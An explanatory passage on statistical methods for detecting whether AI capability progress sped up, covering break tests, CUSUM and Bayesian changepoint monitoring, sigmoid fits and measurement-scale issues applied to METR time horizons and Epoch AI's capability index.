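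The most detailed estimate uses the public ECI. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025, tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest squared error. When the index came out, five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the slopes before and after the bend correspond to doubling times of about 7.2 and 3.9 months, close to METR's seven and four.

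The bent line had an AIC of 43.6, compared with 48.8 for the straight one, and a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4. The AIC figures imply that the bend removes about 42% of the squared error, which corresponds to an F of about 10. If the date of the bend had been fixed in advance, an F of 4.6 would be enough to pass the test. Christiano's threshold nearly doubled when the date came from a search, and the same adjustment here would give a threshold of about 8.5. This adjustment is crude, but it suggests the bend would probably pass a proper test by a small margin.

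Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times, and the bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. The resampled data contain whatever bend the original had, so these results show how much the finding depends on particular AI models. They don't show how often a straight trend would produce a bend like this by chance, which is what a bootstrap test estimates.

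The slope before the bend is estimated from weak data. Four of the six records before April 2024 date from between December 2021 and March 2022, when the best score rose from 104 to 119 points. It then took almost two years to reach 127. This pattern of fast, slow, then fast progress probably reflects imprecise early scores, though a method that allowed two breaks might find both the slowdown and the later speedup. The 90% interval for the first record, DeepMind's Gopher, is 27 points wide, and Epoch AI warns against relying on individual scores from before 2023. It found that leaving them out hardly changed its conclusions, but without them, only two records remain before April 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are less than a point apart.

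The date of the bend also differs between the ECI and METR's horizons. The 90% interval for the bend in the ECI runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which excludes the October date that the same method gives for METR's horizons.

The leading explanation for the bend is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated bend and after the end of the interval around that estimate. A jump in the ECI when reasoning models arrived could explain the gap. If the ECI's slope rose by 7.1 points a year in September 2024, a simultaneous jump of three points would be enough to move the estimated bend back to April. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves in April 2026 favoured separate lines for reasoning and other models, with a one-off gain for reasoning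 models and a slope two to three times as steep.

But some large gains came before o1-preview. On METR's first set of tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record from about 9 minutes to 19 in June 2024. In May, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored four points higher on the ECI than GPT-4o, which had come out eleven days earlier. Neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor Gemini 1.5 Pro is a reasoning model. Each result is noisy, but together they suggest that reasoning models were not the only cause.

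Even if an F test rejects a single straight line, the series may not contain a sharp break, because a curve that bends smoothly upward would also make F large. Epoch AI did not compare its bent line with smooth exponential growth in the ECI. In its later comparison, several smooth curves did nearly as well as the separate lines.

Even if reasoning models were the main cause, several things changed within the same few months, so release dates alone cannot separate their effects. Developers began to train models much more heavily by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and to spend much more computing power on each answer.

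The speed-up may also not extend to AI progress in general. The three measures on which Epoch AI found it mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easier. A fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, had no speed-up. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. But its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so there was little chance of finding a break even if one had occurred.

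## Testing again each time a new model appears

Jaffe and Sherburn searched TasteVal's record for a break once, and their p-value is valid for one search. A forecaster who repeats the search after every release needs a stricter rule. If progress is steady, ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10).

Successive tests of one series reuse almost all the earlier data, so they are not independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm is lower than it would be if they were. An analyst who tests whether an average is zero after each of ten equal batches of data has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. That chance rises with every further test, and most forecasters raise it further by watching several series at once.

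Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that anyone who reruns an ordinary break test indefinitely will, with probability one, signal a break that does not exist. They trace this to the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a sum of random errors strays from zero. Measured in standard deviations, the sum's largest excursions keep growing, though extremely slowly, so it eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

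The simplest fix is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. With ten tests, each may have a false alarm rate of 0.5%, which raises the threshold for a speed-up from 1.6 to 2.6 standard deviations. This works, but the analyst has to know the number of tests in advance, and the higher threshold makes it take longer to detect real breaks.

### Adding up forecast errors

A more efficient rule accumulates evidence from one model to the next. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, in 1954 for inspecting industrial output. The analyst fixes a trend line, uses it to forecast each new model's score, and divides the forecast error by its standard deviation to get z. A running total S then starts at zero and changes with each model:

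new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

The analyst reports a speed-up when S exceeds a limit h. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls k the reference value and h the decision interval. Subtracting k means that S rises only when a model beats the forecast by more than k standard deviations. The floor at zero keeps earlier below-forecast results from hiding a new speed-up.

Suppose a model appears every three months, measurement errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the doubling time falls from seven months to four. Without noise, the next five models would lie 0.6, 1.3, 1.9, 2.6 and 3.2 standard deviations above the old line. With k = 0.5, S would be 0.1, 0.9, 2.4, 4.4 and 7.1 after each model in turn. The choice of h determines when S triggers an alarm.

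| Limit h | Average number of models before a false alarm | Models needed to detect the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 40 | 3 |
| 3 | about 120 | 4 |
| 4 | about 340 | 4 |
| 5 | about 930 | 5 |

The middle column is the *average run length*, which should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift, according to SAS's guide to these charts. Raising h from 2 to 4 makes false alarms more than eight times rarer but delays detection of a real shift by one model, or three months.

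CUSUM is also fairly robust to outliers. A single score that is one doubling too high adds 1.5 to S, and three on-trend models bring S back to zero.

The analyst has to choose k to suit a particular size of change, normally setting it to half the shift that matters. According to *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021), a poor choice can substantially reduce the power to detect a change. The paper also describes an extension by Gary Lorden that covers every change above a minimum size.

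These run lengths assume a known trend line, which is the larger problem for AI data. Kwa and colleagues' interval for METR's doubling time, 166 to 240 days, implies that the slope has a standard deviation of about 0.17 doublings a year. A line that is too flat by this amount will be half a doubling too low after three years. New models will then beat the forecast by one standard deviation on average, and S will eventually exceed any limit even if the pace never changed.

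### Boundaries that widen over time

Chu and colleagues designed their monitoring procedures for a trend that the analyst has to estimate. They fix the overall chance of a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts, by comparing the sum of forecast errors with a limit that grows with each observation. In a second version, called fluctuation monitoring, the analyst re-estimates the trend as data arrive and reports a break when the estimate differs too much from the historical one.

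Fremdt (2013), in *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression*, gives a boundary of this kind. An analyst who fitted the line to m past models and has since seen n new ones reports a break when the sum of forecast errors, minus its lowest value so far, exceeds

c × σ × √m × (1 + n/m) × (n/(n + m))^γ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors and c comes from a table of simulated values. The factor (1 + n/m) allows for the error in the fitted line, which matters more as monitoring goes on. The analyst sets γ between 0 and ½. A higher value lowers the boundary for the first few models and raises it for later ones.

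With 12 past models, a γ of 0 and the same speed-up as before, starting when monitoring starts, the alarm comes at the sixth new model if the analyst accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. It comes at the fifth model if the analyst accepts a 10% chance, and at the fourth if the analyst accepts 25%. Reducing the risk from 25% to 5% therefore delays the alarm by six months.

Later breaks take longer to detect, because the boundary has risen in the meantime. If the speed-up begins after two years of monitoring, the 5% alarm comes at the seventh model after it. The delay would be longer with a plain sum, because it carries all the earlier errors along. Fremdt reduces this effect by subtracting the sum's lowest value so far. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) found that, for late changes, tracking estimates from a moving window also compared well with Chu and colleagues' fluctuation procedure.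 But Fremdt notes that the results depend heavily on the analyst's choice of window size.

Hornik, Leisch and colleagues (2005), in *Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models*, applied their monitoring procedure to German money demand, American labour productivity and stock returns. On AI capability trends, the published values of c would produce too many false alarms. Like the standard sup-F thresholds, they do not suit trend lines, and the error of an extrapolated line grows faster than the formula allows. An analyst can correct for both problems by simulating steady trends with the real release dates and choosing the c at which 5% of them cross the boundary. Fremdt's theory also assumes a long history, free of breaks, from which to estimate the trend. If AI progress sped up in 2024, the usable history starts there and contains perhaps a dozen records.

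### When only the last few models are in doubt

*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) introduced a test that compares a record's last few errors with those of every earlier run of the same length. The p-value is the share of earlier runs whose squared errors add up to at least as much as those of the latest run. The test works even if only one observation is in doubt. Chow's test also has a version for this case, but it is valid only if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

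Andrews and Kim (2003), in *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests*, extended the approach to data with time trends, which makes it suitable for capability series. They used it to check whether a standard relation between interest rates and exchange rates broke down during the 1997 Asian financial crisis.

Testing one new model gives an answer on the day it is scored but can't distinguish an outlier from a break. Testing three together reduces the effect of a single fluke but takes about six months longer at one model a quarter. A longer history of earlier models makes the p-value more accurate but never makes detection certain, because only the few new models provide information about the new trend. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* makes the same point when it describes such tests as not consistent.

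Andrews's test is also meant for a single use. Suppose a forecaster raises an alarm whenever the newest error is the largest so far. If progress is steady and the errors could equally well have come in any order, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 17 for the seventeenth model, 1 in 18 for the eighteenth, and so on. The chance of at least one false alarm is 38% over ten releases and 50% over sixteen, and it approaches certainty as releases continue.

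### A probability for every possible break date

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) assigns a probability to each possible *run length*, the number of observations since the last break, instead of using an alarm limit. The analyst supplies the *hazard*, H, which is the chance that a break occurs at any given observation, and a starting belief about what a new trend might look like.

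Each run length has its own fitted trend and therefore its own forecast. When a score arrives, the algorithm works out how probable that score was under each forecast and updates the list:

run continues: old probability × probability of the score × (1 − H)

new run starts: the sum, over all runs, of old probability × probability of the score × H

Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to one. The algorithm then refits each run's trend with the new score and forecasts the next score by averaging the runs' forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether a break has happened, since a break with a 30% probability gets 30% of the weight.

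Suppose a forecaster is sure that the old trend has held until now. If it continues, the next score has a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings around the forecast. If a new trend has begun, the forecaster expects the same average score, but with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. The table shows the probability that the new model began a new trend.

| Score above the old trend | Breaks expected every 12 models | Breaks expected every 40 models |
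|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 doublings | 33% | 12% |
| 2 doublings | 79% | 52% |

A surprise of one doubling barely changes the forecaster's initial 8% and 2.5%. A higher hazard, which means expecting breaks more often, shortens the delay in detecting them but produces more false alarms, as lowering the threshold h does in a CUSUM.

Checking repeatedly does no harm here if the assumptions are right. When the algorithm gives an 80% probability of a break, a break will have occurred about 80% of the time, however often the forecaster checks. But the assumptions are hard to justify for AI. Adams and MacKay expected a break every 250 observations in their 4,050 measurements from a borehole, and every 250 trading days in American share prices from 1972 to 1975. Nobody can estimate how often breaks occur in AI progress from one or two disputed examples.

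A forecaster would also need to change some features of the original algorithm. It models the observations within a run as scattered around a constant level, so a growing series needs a trend line instead, which the modular design allows. It treats the parameters before and after a break as unrelated, although the new pace of AI progress is likely to be fairly close to the old one. It can also misclassify an outlier as a break. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) models outliers as a separate possibility, which a series with scores like GPT-5.6 Sol's would require.

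### The Rosetta Stone simulation

The best-known attempt to work out how quickly an AI acceleration would show up in benchmark data used none of these methods. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which they knew when progress sped up and by how much. In their example settings, 600 models come out over ten years and capability rises by 3.5 units in total, with random errors of 0.05 units. From a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, progress runs two, four or eight times as fast. The difficulty of the 30 benchmarks keeps rising at the old pace. Each model is tested on a random quarter of them, and Ho and colleagues discard scores too close to 0 or 100%.

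They then use only the scores. They estimate every model's capability with the joint fit behind the ECI, fit a two-part line to the frontier models without fixing the break date in advance, and check whether the slope doubles as it does in the real data.

With moderate noise and all models accelerating, a doubling in the speed of progress was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had little effect.

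The rule can report a change after three months because it relies on a slope measured over three months, which is also why its false alarm rate averages 38%. In the example settings, fifteen models come out in that time, and the slope estimated from them has a standard deviation of about 0.18 units a year, when the true slope is 0.35. On a steady trend, any given three-month stretch has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking at least twice as fast as it is. With four times the noise, the chance is about 30%. The rule also searches for the date that fits best, which gives it many chances to find a steep stretch.

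Raising the required ratio from two to three would remove many false alarms, but the rule would then miss a real doubling of speed unless noise exaggerated it. Waiting for a longer stretch of data would make the slope estimate more precise but delay detection. The rule's speed may be partly luck, since an alarm two months into a real acceleration might have occurred without it. That would help explain why the rule detected an eightfold acceleration no faster than a doubling, a result that surprised Ho and colleagues.

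An alarm from this rule is weak evidence. If one monitoring period in five contained a real doubling and the rule caught all of them, only about 40% of the periods with an alarm would contain a real doubling.

Detection would also be slower with real data. The simulation has 60 models a year, while the public ECI had 17 record-setting models in the four years to December 2025, or about one a quarter. Three months after a real acceleration, there might be only one new record to judge it by.

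Ho and colleagues recommend the rule only for flagging cases and suggest that methods from the literature on time series or sequential testing might be more reliable. In their shorter summary for Epoch AI's website, they write that the two-fold speed-up is "reliably" detected within two to three months, but they do not give the false alarm rate. They add that real accelerations may be gradual, with no single breakpoint to find.

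### Alarms proposed since

Nobody seems to have followed the suggestion directly by publishing a sequential test with a known false alarm rate for the ECI or METR's horizons. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves in April 2026 came closest to monitoring. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more model and repeated both steps. This shows which curve would have forecast best, but it does not limit how often a forecaster would have announced a break by mistake. Epoch AI calls its method for judging which curves are close to the best an approximate technique, not a formal test.

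The test that supplies the scores can cause part of the delay. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates evaluators who want to know when models reach a time horizon of about two weeks but cannot afford to run the longest tasks. When they use a weighted average of success rates, a tight budget delays detection and sometimes prevents it. The lag does not appear with METR's logistic curve. However, the simulation assumes that success follows a logistic curve, and METR's estimates for the strongest models are most doubtful where that assumption matters most. The evaluators are also trying to detect a capability level, which is easier than detecting a change in the rate of progress.

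Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose an alarm for AI companies' safety rules. It goes off when a company's models have improved at least five times as fast as the company's earlier trend for at least three months. The pace comes from two ECI scores:

pace = (newest score − earlier score) / time between the two releases

The earlier model must be at least three months older, so frequent releases do not prevent an alarm. The baseline comes from a fixed period, such as 2024, because a gradual acceleration would also raise a moving baseline and might never trigger the rule.

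The factor of five comes from OpenAI's safety framework, which refers to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's framework refers to a doubled pace, which Anterola and colleagues take to mean doubled for a year. Five times the normal pace for three months and twice the normal pace for a year both add one extra year's worth of normal progress.

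Anterola and colleagues give no false alarm rate, but a rough estimate is possible. Their baseline for Anthropic is about 16 points a year on the AECI, or four points in three months, and an alarm requires a gain of about 20 points in that time. Even if both scores were as uncertain as o1-mini's on the public index, their difference would have a standard deviation of only about two points, so measurement error would almost never produce a false alarm. The rule did not flag Claude Mythos Preview, at about 2.7 times the baseline pace, and it would not flag a tripling of the pace that lasted for years.

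## How much a dozen frontier results can settle

Every way of spotting a break requires results from new models. The wait for them can be calculated from how often results arrive, how much they scatter around the trend and how large the change is.

### How many results a speed-up needs

Suppose each result misses the true trend by a random error with standard deviation s. The slope of a least-squares line then has a standard error of s/√Σ(t − t̄)², where t is each model's release date and t̄ is the average date. When n results arrive at equal intervals of Δ, the sum comes to Δ²n(n² − 1)/12, so

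standard error of the slope = s / (Δ√(n(n² − 1)/12))

Each new result helps average out errors and lengthens the period that the trend line covers. Doubling the number of results therefore cuts the standard error of the line's slope by almost two thirds.

Suppose a new frontier result arrives every two months, results scatter around the trend by half a doubling, and the analyst knows the old slope exactly. If the doubling time falls from seven months, the long-run figure that Kwa and colleagues found, to four, the slope rises by 1.29 doublings a year, from 1.71 to 3. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level, this gain has to be at least 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach the threshold plus 0.84 so that four outcomes in five land above it. Eight results give a standard error of 0.46, which is just small enough, so detection takes about 16 months. With seven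 results, the chance of detection is only 62%.

This calculation lets the new line start anywhere, because a speed-up may come with a jump. If the trend can bend but not jump, the new line must start on the old one, and the standard error shrinks to s/(Δ√(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6)). About five results, or ten months, are then enough. But the 2024 data give little support to that assumption, since Epoch AI found both a one-off gain and a steeper slope when reasoning models arrived.

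| Version of the example | Results needed after the break | Months |
|---|---|---|
| As above, jump allowed | 8 | 16 |
| Trend may only bend | 5 | 10 |
| Jump allowed, scatter halved | 6 | 12 |
| Jump allowed, one result a month | 13 | 13 |
| Jump allowed, old slope estimated from equally many results | 10 | 20 |
| Jump allowed, smaller speed-up, from 131 days to 3.6 months | 14 | 28 |

Having twice as many releases would shorten the wait by only three months, because the trend line still has to cover a long enough period. The last row uses METR's doubling time since 2023 and the one Faisal reports for November 2026. Even if METR had not changed its tasks in between, confirming a speed-up of that size would take more than two years.

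A dozen results after a break would be enough to estimate the new slope fairly precisely. The 95% interval would be ±0.49 doublings a year, so an estimated doubling time of four months would have an interval of 3.4 to 4.8 months. At those rates, growth over the next year would be between about 6-fold and 11-fold.

More often, though, a dozen results are the whole record. If the break falls in the middle, the analyst has six results on each side and has to estimate both slopes. The chance of detecting the same change drops to about 24%, even if the analyst knows the date of the break in advance. Breaks that pass the test will also look too large, because the measured gain has to exceed about 2 doublings a year to be significant, which is 1.5 times the true gain.

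All these figures assume independent errors, but neighbouring results often share errors, for instance because they come from the same company's models or depend on the same few long tasks. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.5, power with eight results falls from 79% to 57%.

Errors that grow with task length are worse, because more results do not average them out. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the measured slope since 2023 rose by 0.57 doublings a year, almost half of the gain in the example, without any new model.

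Even with inside information, the estimate covers a wide range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It reports that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the earlier doubling time was four months, the current one could be between 1.3 and 3.1 months.

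### Curves that agree about the past

So far the choice has been between one straight line and two. Progress may also speed up gradually, and a gradual curve is even harder to tell from a line. Suppose the slope rises by half a doubling a year, every year, for three years. The straight line that best fits this curve is never more than 0.4 doublings away from it, which is less than the scatter of a single result. Eighteen results over the three years would detect the curvature only about 30% of the time. But the two forecasts soon separate:

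| Time after the three years | 0 | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon on the curve, as a multiple of the horizon on the line | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 7.3 |

A fourth year of results would raise the power to about 83%, but by then a forecast based on the wrong shape would already be off by a factor of 2.6.

Epoch AI compared eight such shapes on real data in April 2026. Three were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, and separate lines for reasoning and other models. The other five were smooth curves that steepen, from one that accelerates only logarithmically to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted all eight to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML.

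Epoch AI scored the curves by *expanding-window cross-validation*, fitting each one to progressively longer stretches of the data and checking its forecasts against later results. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons and in June 2024 for the ECI. Before running the comparison, Epoch AI chose the forecast error over the six months after each window as its main measure. It also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. One of the four draws a line between successive record results so that more frequent releases are not mistaken for faster progress.

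Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, and on these the separate lines for reasoning models predicted best overall. That success is partly due to hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models when none had come out.

On each measure, several other accelerating curves fit almost as well as the best one, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a growth rate. To compare the curves, it dropped one result at a time, or a tenth of the record, and checked whether the ranking changed. It counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. A ranking that can change when one model's result is removed is a poor basis for choosing between a steady trend and a hyperbola.

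WeirdML is the exception because a straight line fits it best, but it has only one year of results from before reasoning models. By the formula, six results in a year, with the scatter from the example, leave the old slope uncertain by 0.72 doublings a year. Even if the new slope were known perfectly, the chance of detecting the fall in doubling time from seven months to four would be about 43%. Not finding a break on WeirdML is therefore weak evidence that no break occurred.

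A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's individual successes and failures, published as a blog post in February 2026, ran into the same difficulty. It fitted four shapes of growth to the data: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four predicted the outcomes equally well, with a Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) of about 0.067. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most six points.

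The forecasts depended almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. The straight line and the quadratic reached a one-month horizon almost a year apart, and the curve that levels off almost never reached it. A METR researcher replied that a longer record, going back to GPT-2 in 2019, would probably favour a straight line or something slightly steeper. The author refitted all four shapes to every model METR had measured, and the gap between them shrank to about three points.

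The forecast dates were less sensitive to the level of the horizons. The post compared two definitions of 80% success. One covers only tasks of average difficulty for their length, and the other averages over all tasks of a given length, including the unusually hard ones. The resulting horizons differed by a factor of about ten, but the expected date of a very distant milestone moved by only about 0.9 years because the slope was the same under both definitions. A forecaster can get the dates roughly right despite a large error in the level, but only if the shape of the trend is right.

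### The sigmoid hypothesis

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, preprint, 9 February 2026) gave the most pessimistic reading of METR's data. It fitted a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential, grows fastest at its *inflection point*, and then levels off. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid and put the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues used 15 record-setting models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and put the inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

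A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, so the inflection date implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons at the time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Interpolating between them puts the frontier at about 1 hour 43 minutes in early June, so the curve levels off at about three and a half hours.

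Later models went far beyond that ceiling. METR had already estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, though the interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 in March. METR's newer tasks give somewhat longer horizons. GPT-5's rose by 55%, for example, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it at a little over five hours. That is about the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, and by November the best models had reached a working week, which is more than seven times as long.

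The way Ge and colleagues fitted the curve helps explain the error. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% therefore adds 188 to the total squared error, while predicting double GPT-4's four minutes adds only 16. As a result, a handful of models from late 2024 onwards determined the sigmoid's three parameters. The average squared error in minutes was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors.

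They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a language model's capability is its basic ability multiplied by a gain from reasoning, and each factor follows its own sigmoid:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. The base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning gain was due to pass its own in June 2026. On this view, growth looked exponential because reasoning arrived just as gains from the older technology were running out, and only another breakthrough would sustain that growth.

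This model stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. The seven-month doubling trend implies a horizon of five to seven hours by then. In the model, base ability had almost stopped growing by that point and reasoning was halfway up its curve, so the horizon could at most roughly double, to about 14 hours, or a little over 20 on the newer tasks. The November results are above those limits too.

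Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially, then more and more slowly as each component saturates, and finally levels off. In this simplified version the doubling time never shortens. It has shortened in METR's record since 2024, so the theorem describes the data less well than the preprint suggests.

The failure of these two curves does not refute the idea of successive technologies. Growth could still level off later, even if the record so far is rising. METR explains that it does not fit S-curves because the left side of one looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. An S-curve fitted to METR's data is therefore of little use for predicting a plateau or ruling one out. The later conference version, *Position*, kept the claim that the inflection had passed and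 added a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply from May 2026, placed the sigmoid forecast first in a list of curves that experts expected to flatten too soon. The list also included United Nations projections of birth rates and official forecasts of solar power. The essay accepts that every exponential ends but sees no reason why it should end just when someone analyses it. When the process behind a trend is unknown, it proposes *Lindy's law*, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. For a trend of age a, the chance that it ends within the next b years is

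b / (a + b)

Dating the trend from 2019 makes it seven years old and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

The rule gives a sensible default, but it needs a starting date. If the trend worth forecasting is the faster one that began in 2024, it was about two years old in May 2026, and the chance that it ends within two years is 50%. Assuming that the trend broke in 2024 more than doubles the estimated chance, even though the rule was meant to avoid the question of whether it broke.

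### Many results, few sources

Nearly every analysis above relies on METR's time horizons or the ECI, and many analyses of the same measurements provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Costa measured the problem by auditing public evidence up to 12 August 2026, covering 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. Of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's second set of tasks.

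Costa measured that concentration by squaring each source's share and adding the results, an index economists use for market power. The sum was 0.542, and one divided by 0.542 is 1.85. The 71 measurements are therefore as diverse as if they had come from fewer than two equally large sources, although the record includes 16.

Even 52 probably overstates how many independent measurements METR contributed. Costa found both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 models, which makes 52. The two horizons for a model come from one set of runs and one fitted curve, so an unusual set of long tasks would distort both. Costa does not blame METR, whose openness about its limitations made the audit possible. The audit's percentages also don't describe all AI evaluation, because Costa chose the sample partly for a planned study of computing power.

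Epoch AI's three measures that show acceleration also overlap. The mathematics index uses the same kind of benchmarks as the ECI, and all three measures largely track models from the same companies. Their agreement makes it unlikely that one faulty task produced the speed-up, but it is weaker evidence against a bias that affects all programming and mathematics tests.

Costa also found that the public record cannot show why the trend changed. If the frontier sped up because companies increased their use of computing power faster, the trend would be straight when plotted against computing power, even though it bends when plotted against dates. Only seven systems had both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training, which is too few to check this. Of the 27 systems whose developers keep the model private, 19 had no such estimate, including every one from 2026.

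### A bend on one scale can vanish on another

Choosing the vertical axis raises the same problem. Better models must get higher capability scores, but nothing determines how far apart the scores should be. Rescaling the scores with any formula that preserves their order gives an equally valid ranking, but most such formulas change the shape of the trend.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 12. In hours, the step between them is larger than all progress up to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The sigmoid's inflection point also depends on the scale. It is on 6 June 2025 when the horizon is measured in hours, but on a logarithmic scale the curve has no inflection point and its growth rate declines from beginning to end.

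A break in the doubling time can also disappear when progress is measured by task difficulty instead of task length. Suppose that each doubling of task length beyond one hour adds only four sevenths as much difficulty for AI models as each doubling below it. If the models' ability grew at a steady rate, their time horizon would double every seven months until it reached one hour, and every four months afterwards.

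Nguyen and Fithian checked METR's tasks for this kind of distortion and found that difficulty for AI models rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. So the data offer little support for the four-sevenths explanation at one hour. Nobody had the data to check above about 30 hours, where METR's second set of tasks stops.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons behave more like a measure of ability than of task length. They estimated each model's ability directly, on a scale where one more unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. After a simple rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996. Their own horizons, which allow for the flat stretch, matched less closely. METR's straight-line method mostly smooths away the flat stretch,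 which could otherwise have distorted the trend while the frontier was crossing it in 2023 and 2024. The bend in METR's chart is therefore also a bend in ability as they measure it.

That finding depends on the assumption that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. If longer tasks separate them more sharply than very short ones, steady progress would appear to speed up once the frontier moved from the very short tasks to the longer ones. METR's shortest tasks come from a different collection than most of the rest, and the frontier moved past them at about the time of the suspected break.

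The ECI may have a similar problem. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are also the subjects in which reasoning models are strongest. One critic calculated that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The index allows for differences in sharpness, but only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shape. WeirdML, a single test with fairly low sharpness, shows no bend. That would be expected if the bend elsewhere came from the tests, but it would be equally expected if companies had trained their models for other kinds of work.

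The best scale depends on its purpose. Hours of human work suit estimates of labour costs, and odds of success suit comparisons between tests. A logarithmic scale is useful for forecasting because the horizons have stayed close to a straight line on it for years. That past fit doesn't guarantee that equal steps on the chart are equal steps in ability.

The order of the models and the date on which the frontier first passed a given level are the same on every scale. "The best model could complete week-long tasks half the time by November 2026" is true whether the axis shows hours, doublings or ECI points. People can check a forecast of a date without agreeing on a scale, although the extrapolation behind it still depends on one.

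Comparing how long two groups of models took to cover the same range also gives the same answer on every scale. The frontier crosses each level only once, so the comparison needs a second group. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can serve as that group because they reach the same levels later. If the bend comes from the scale, their progress should speed up at the same horizon as the frontier's did, whatever the date. If it comes from a change in AI development, their progress should speed up when developers adopted the new methods, whatever level their models had reached by then.

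METR currently has too little data for this test. In Costa's record, none of the 35 open-weight systems has a time horizon on the newer tasks, and METR's first set covered only a few, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. METR could measure a dozen older open-weight models without creating new tasks, and we would learn more about the 2024 break from those results than we could from the next dozen frontier results.

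## The jump at Claude Mythos Preview and the models after it

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. It scored well above the trend line through earlier Claude models. Anthropic then had to judge whether the company's progress had sped up and, if so, whether AI was the cause. Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for AI that compresses roughly two years of AI research progress into one.

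The two questions need different evidence. Scores plotted against dates can show that a slope changed, but not why.

### Three break dates, three ratios

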